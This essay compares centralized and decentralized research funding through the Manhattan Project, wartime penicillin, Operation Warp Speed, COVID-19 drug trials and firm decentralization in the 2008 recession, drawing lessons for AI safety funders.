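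In May 1942 the five methods seemed about equally promising. Scherer reports that officials expected each to cost around $100 million, so all five would have cost nearly as much as OSRD spent during the whole war. The scientists in charge still proposed building pilot plants for all five, because Germany might be working on a bomb and even a short delay could be disastrous. The army began construction before the research was finished.

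This was a sensible decision because, as Scherer found, the experts' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 their favorites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The centrifuge proved unworkable, and officials canceled its production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion did help produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but only in combination with the magnetic method. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. If the government had funded only the two favorites, it would have lost one and had no magnetic plant to make up for the other's problems.

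Scherer counts four methods that continued into production. Gross and Sampat count three still viable by spring 1943, because they consider the heavy-water method abandoned soon after the centrifuge. On either count, at least one of the five methods failed, and the program still reached its goal.

OSRD hedged in medicine too, with a similar result. Bush and others at first considered chemical synthesis the best way to make large amounts of penicillin, but the medical committee also helped firms produce it from mold. Synthesis yielded no useful quantities during the war. Production from mold rose from 40 million units a month in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat about 40 patients a month at the start and nearly 650,000 at the end.

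Funding both methods reportedly made firms slow to build plants for growing penicillin, because a breakthrough in synthesis could have made those plants worthless. Similarly, an AI safety organization may hesitate to hire for a five-year program if its main funder is openly paying a rival team to make that program unnecessary. A funder could reduce this problem by promising to cover the organization's losses if the rival approach succeeds.

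Both cases support funding several methods at once, and in each a single central authority funded all of them. It could afford several large failures, and its leaders were willing to keep funding methods they thought less promising. They could also see that the methods differed. A magnet and a reactor rely on different physics, so a flaw in one is unlikely to ruin the other.

### The method that the central program rejected

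Although the central program had five methods under way, it had left out a sixth that turned out to be useful, liquid thermal diffusion. In this method, liquid uranium hexafluoride fills the space between two upright pipes, one inside the other. The inner pipe is hot and the outer one is cold, so the lighter uranium gathers near the hot wall and rises. The physicist Philip Abelson was studying this at the Carnegie Institution in 1940. According to *Liquid Thermal Diffusion*, the uranium committee considered the idea briefly and decided it was not worth pursuing.

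Abelson found another sponsor in the navy, which wanted nuclear-powered submarines. By the Nuclear Museum's account, the navy gave him $100,000 for his research, about a thousandth of what officials expected each of the five main methods to cost. He moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in June 1941 and later began building a pilot plant in Philadelphia.

By spring 1944 the Manhattan Project's magnetic and gaseous diffusion plants were both in serious trouble. According to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote in late April to the project's director, General Leslie Groves, about Abelson's progress. Groves hadn't kept up with the navy's research, because Roosevelt had ordered that the army run the bomb project without the navy. Groves then had a full thermal diffusion plant built in 69 days. It produced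 slightly enriched uranium, which the magnetic plant could enrich further.

An independent funder had supported a useful method for almost three years after the central experts rejected it. Its leaders didn't have to believe the method was the best way to build a bomb, because they wanted it for submarines. A second AI safety funder with different beliefs might provide the same kind of benefit, which in this case cost only $100,000.

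But the navy couldn't have built the full plant as quickly, and the slightly enriched uranium would have been of little use for a bomb without Groves's other plants. The separation between the two programs also caused delay. The Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant* quotes Abelson recalling that he was told to take a written summary of his results to a theater balcony one evening, where a man would approach him at eight o'clock and identify himself. If Groves had received regular reports from the navy, he could have considered the method before his own plants ran into trouble.

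The best arrangement would probably have combined the navy's independent budget with routine reports to Groves. AI safety funders can do this more easily, since most of their grants aren't military secrets. But a central funder also has to reconsider rejected proposals when others make progress on them, and it may not get around to this if it has a long queue.

### A central program for vaccines

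In February 2020 an adviser to President Trump called for a "Manhattan Project" to develop several COVID-19 vaccine candidates at once. The government announced Operation Warp Speed that spring. It channeled most of the money through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency that until then had been authorized to spend less than $3 billion over five years. Gross and Sampat report that BARDA's pandemic contracts had reached $26.5 billion by April 2021, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. The National Institutes of Health, normally a far larger funder of medical research, had spent roughly $4 billion.

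Warp Speed supported eight vaccines and announced six of them. The six used three technologies, with two companies working on each. Moderna and Pfizer, for example, used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make part of the virus. The program's managers chose candidates that seemed likely to enter trials by the end of 2020 and that manufacturers could produce in large quantities soon afterwards. The government also paid for factories and doses before the trials finished, so some of that money would have been wasted if a vaccine had failed.

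Using different technologies made it less likely that all the vaccines would fail. Suppose each technology has a 50% chance of working against the virus, and if it works, each company using it has a 70% chance of success. Six companies using one technology then have a 50% chance of producing at least one vaccine, while six companies split evenly among three technologies have an 84% chance. One central funder can get this benefit if it knows which assumptions the projects share, as Warp Speed did.

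The previous record for developing a vaccine was four years. By spring 2021, doctors in the United States were using three COVID-19 vaccines, all from the six candidates that Warp Speed had announced. But nobody can know what would have happened that year if the government had done nothing, and other efforts deserve some of the credit. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA for years before the pandemic. Pfizer took no research money from the program, although the government agreed to buy its doses. China and Russia also developed vaccines outside the program. Some economists argued that Warp Speed should have funded more candidates because the benefit of ending the pandemic sooner was so large. One estimate put the total cost of the pandemic to Americans at $16 trillion.

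Gross and Sampat similarly argue that, in crises generally, spending too little on research can be far more harmful than spending too much, so a program that looks wasteful afterwards may still have been the right choice. AI safety funders could use the same reasoning to justify funding overlapping projects, provided the only risk is wasted money.

Warp Speed also had a goal everyone could recognize. A vaccine trial compares infections in two groups, and its managers know within months whether the vaccine works. The program could therefore pay for several candidates and choose between them based on the results. AI safety funders rarely get feedback that clear in time, so choosing well at the start matters more for them.

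The pandemic also gives some support to having new funders. The National Institutes of Health normally relies on slow outside reviews, so in 2020 it resorted to adding money to existing grants, which needed none. Gross and Sampat judge that BARDA and private efforts like Fast Grants were extremely useable because established agencies had trouble changing direction. These newer funders were free of old procedures. BARDA was a government program with billions of dollars and Fast Grants was a small private fund, so neither size nor central authority explains their speed.

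### Too many trials of one drug

The search for drugs to treat COVID-19 went less well in the United States. Many research groups started their own trials, and a large number tested the same malaria drug, hydroxychloroquine. Gross and Sampat found no office that looked for gaps in the research or prevented duplication. This mattered because all these trials had to recruit from a limited number of sick patients.

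Splitting patients among many small trials can waste a lot of information. Suppose 25% of hospital patients die with normal care, a new drug lowers this to 22%, and 10,000 patients are willing to take part in research. A single trial that gives the drug to half of them has about a 94% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual standard of statistical significance. If 50 groups each run a trial with 200 patients instead, each trial has only about a 7% chance of detecting it. If the drug did nothing, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of the 50 trials would wrongly report a benefit.

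Researchers can recover much of the lost information by combining the small trials, but only if the groups measured the same outcomes in the same way and published all their results. Combining trials also takes time. And if half the groups are testing a drug that others have already tested enough, their patients cannot help test a different one.

Britain's RECOVERY trial was much more centralized. Hospitals across the country enrolled patients in the same trial, which compared several treatments with usual care. By June 2020 its investigators had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among those who needed oxygen. OSRD's medical committee had coordinated penicillin trials in a similar way during the war. The drug was scarce, so the committee collected it from manufacturers and had it distributed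 free to hospitals in return for detailed reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients.

In the American trials, each research group could choose its own drug, and many chose the same one. AI safety funders could also end up backing similar projects, even if they decide independently. Publishing a list of current grants would help, but it wouldn't be enough if every funder still wanted its own version of the most popular project.

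The strongest reason for central control of the trials, though, was the shortage of patients, and most AI safety projects don't depend on anything in similarly fixed supply. Two teams can test the same model without using it up. Large clusters of AI chips and experienced research leaders are more like the patients, because when one project uses them, fewer are left for others. Funders therefore have more reason to coordinate large experiments than small ones.

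Gross and Sampat think the United States needed something closer to OSRD for the pandemic as a whole. In a 2023 summary, they point out that there was no Warp Speed for tests, treatments, contact tracing or safety in schools. But they also see limits to the wartime model. OSRD worked mainly for the military, which could tell researchers what it needed and order soldiers to use the result. In the pandemic, the users included hospitals, schools, businesses and eventually almost everyone. AI safety research also has several kinds of users, and a funder can't order an AI company to adopt a new monitoring method, for instance.

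### Which firms coped best with the Great Recession?

Wars and pandemics are too few and too different for a good comparison between centralized and decentralized responses. Recessions affect thousands of firms at once, and some of those firms give local managers much more authority than others do. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times*, used this variation to test two opposing predictions about the recession after the 2008 financial crisis.

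On the "centralist" view, a crisis requires hard, coordinated decisions, such as closing a plant, that local managers will resist. On the "localist" view, conditions change too fast for headquarters to keep up, so the people closest to customers should decide. Executives at DuPont had the same argument during the recession of 1920 and 1921. One wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis, and another wanted to give each product division control of its own business. The company gave the divisions control in September 1921, after months of debate and growing losses.

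Aghion and colleagues express the disagreement as a simple model. A plant manager knows more than headquarters but sometimes prefers a choice that is bad for profits. If headquarters keeps control, it can watch the early results and correct a bad choice, but it has to pay for the monitoring. The gain from centralizing is

G = P × (1 − α) × k − C

where α is the chance that the manager's preferred choice is also the most profitable one, k is the loss when it isn't, P is the chance that headquarters can recognize a bad choice from early results, and C is the cost of monitoring. The table uses illustrative values, with α at 0.7 and C at 1.

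| Situation | P | k | Gain from centralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.8 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Crisis in which bad choices cost more | 0.8 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Crisis in which early results are also hard to interpret | 0.2 | 15 | −0.1 |

Centralists expect a crisis to raise k, while localists expect it to lower P. Either effect could matter more, so Aghion and colleagues used data to test which one did.

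They used two surveys. In the first, conducted mostly in 2006, interviewers asked plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on new products, marketing and hiring. The interviewers scored the answers without the managers' knowledge and without knowing how well the firms were performing. About 1,300 of these firms had usable sales figures. The second survey covered about 8,800 American plants and added questions about prices and pay raises. Its respondents were asked in 2010 about conditions in 2005, so some may have misremembered.

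The researchers measured how badly the recession hit each industry by the fall in its exports. In the industries whose exports fell, sales at centralized firms in the ten-country survey shrank by 11.8% a year, compared with 8.2% at decentralized ones. In the other industries there was almost no difference. Among American plants in hard-hit industries, the gap was 3.5 percentage points, nearly the same as in the survey. Decentralized firms also did better on productivity, so they weren't just keeping up sales at the expense of efficiency.

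The evidence also fits the localist explanation. Decentralized plants had a greater advantage in industries where firms added and dropped more products, a sign that conditions were changing quickly. NBER's *Decentralization Helps Firms Cope with Downturns* (2017) adds that firms did relatively better if they let managers decide what to produce than if they delegated only decisions about labor and equipment. The equivalent for a funder would be to let grantees choose their research topics and not just whom to hire.

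However, Aghion (2021) cites a survey from the worst of the recession that found decisions had become more centralized among top executives. Taking control may feel natural in an emergency even when it makes matters worse.

Nobody assigned firms to be centralized or decentralized, so another difference between them could explain part of the result. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing plants within the same firm and by checking earlier years, when decentralized firms had grown no faster. The advantage appeared in 2008 and disappeared after about five years. The researchers also stress that decentralization is a poor choice in many environments.

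In AI safety, a funder often can't tell from early results whether a research program is working, so P is low, which favors delegating. But if a badly chosen program could speed up dangerous AI development, k is high, which favors keeping control. The model's formula multiplies P by k, so the two effects offset each other. Control is most valuable where a funder can recognize a harmful project early, for example with a quick screen like the FTX Future Fund's.

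This can be reconciled with Gross and Sampat's view that research should be more concentrated when results are hard to judge, because they are discussing which researchers to choose, while the model is about how closely to supervise researchers already chosen. A funder can select a few groups it trusts and then let them choose their methods, as OSRD did.

Every plant in the study still belonged to a parent company that could close it or replace its manager. The comparison therefore supports giving more authority to grantmakers, regrantors and grantees who depend on the same central funder. It doesn't test whether several funders with their own money would do better than one.
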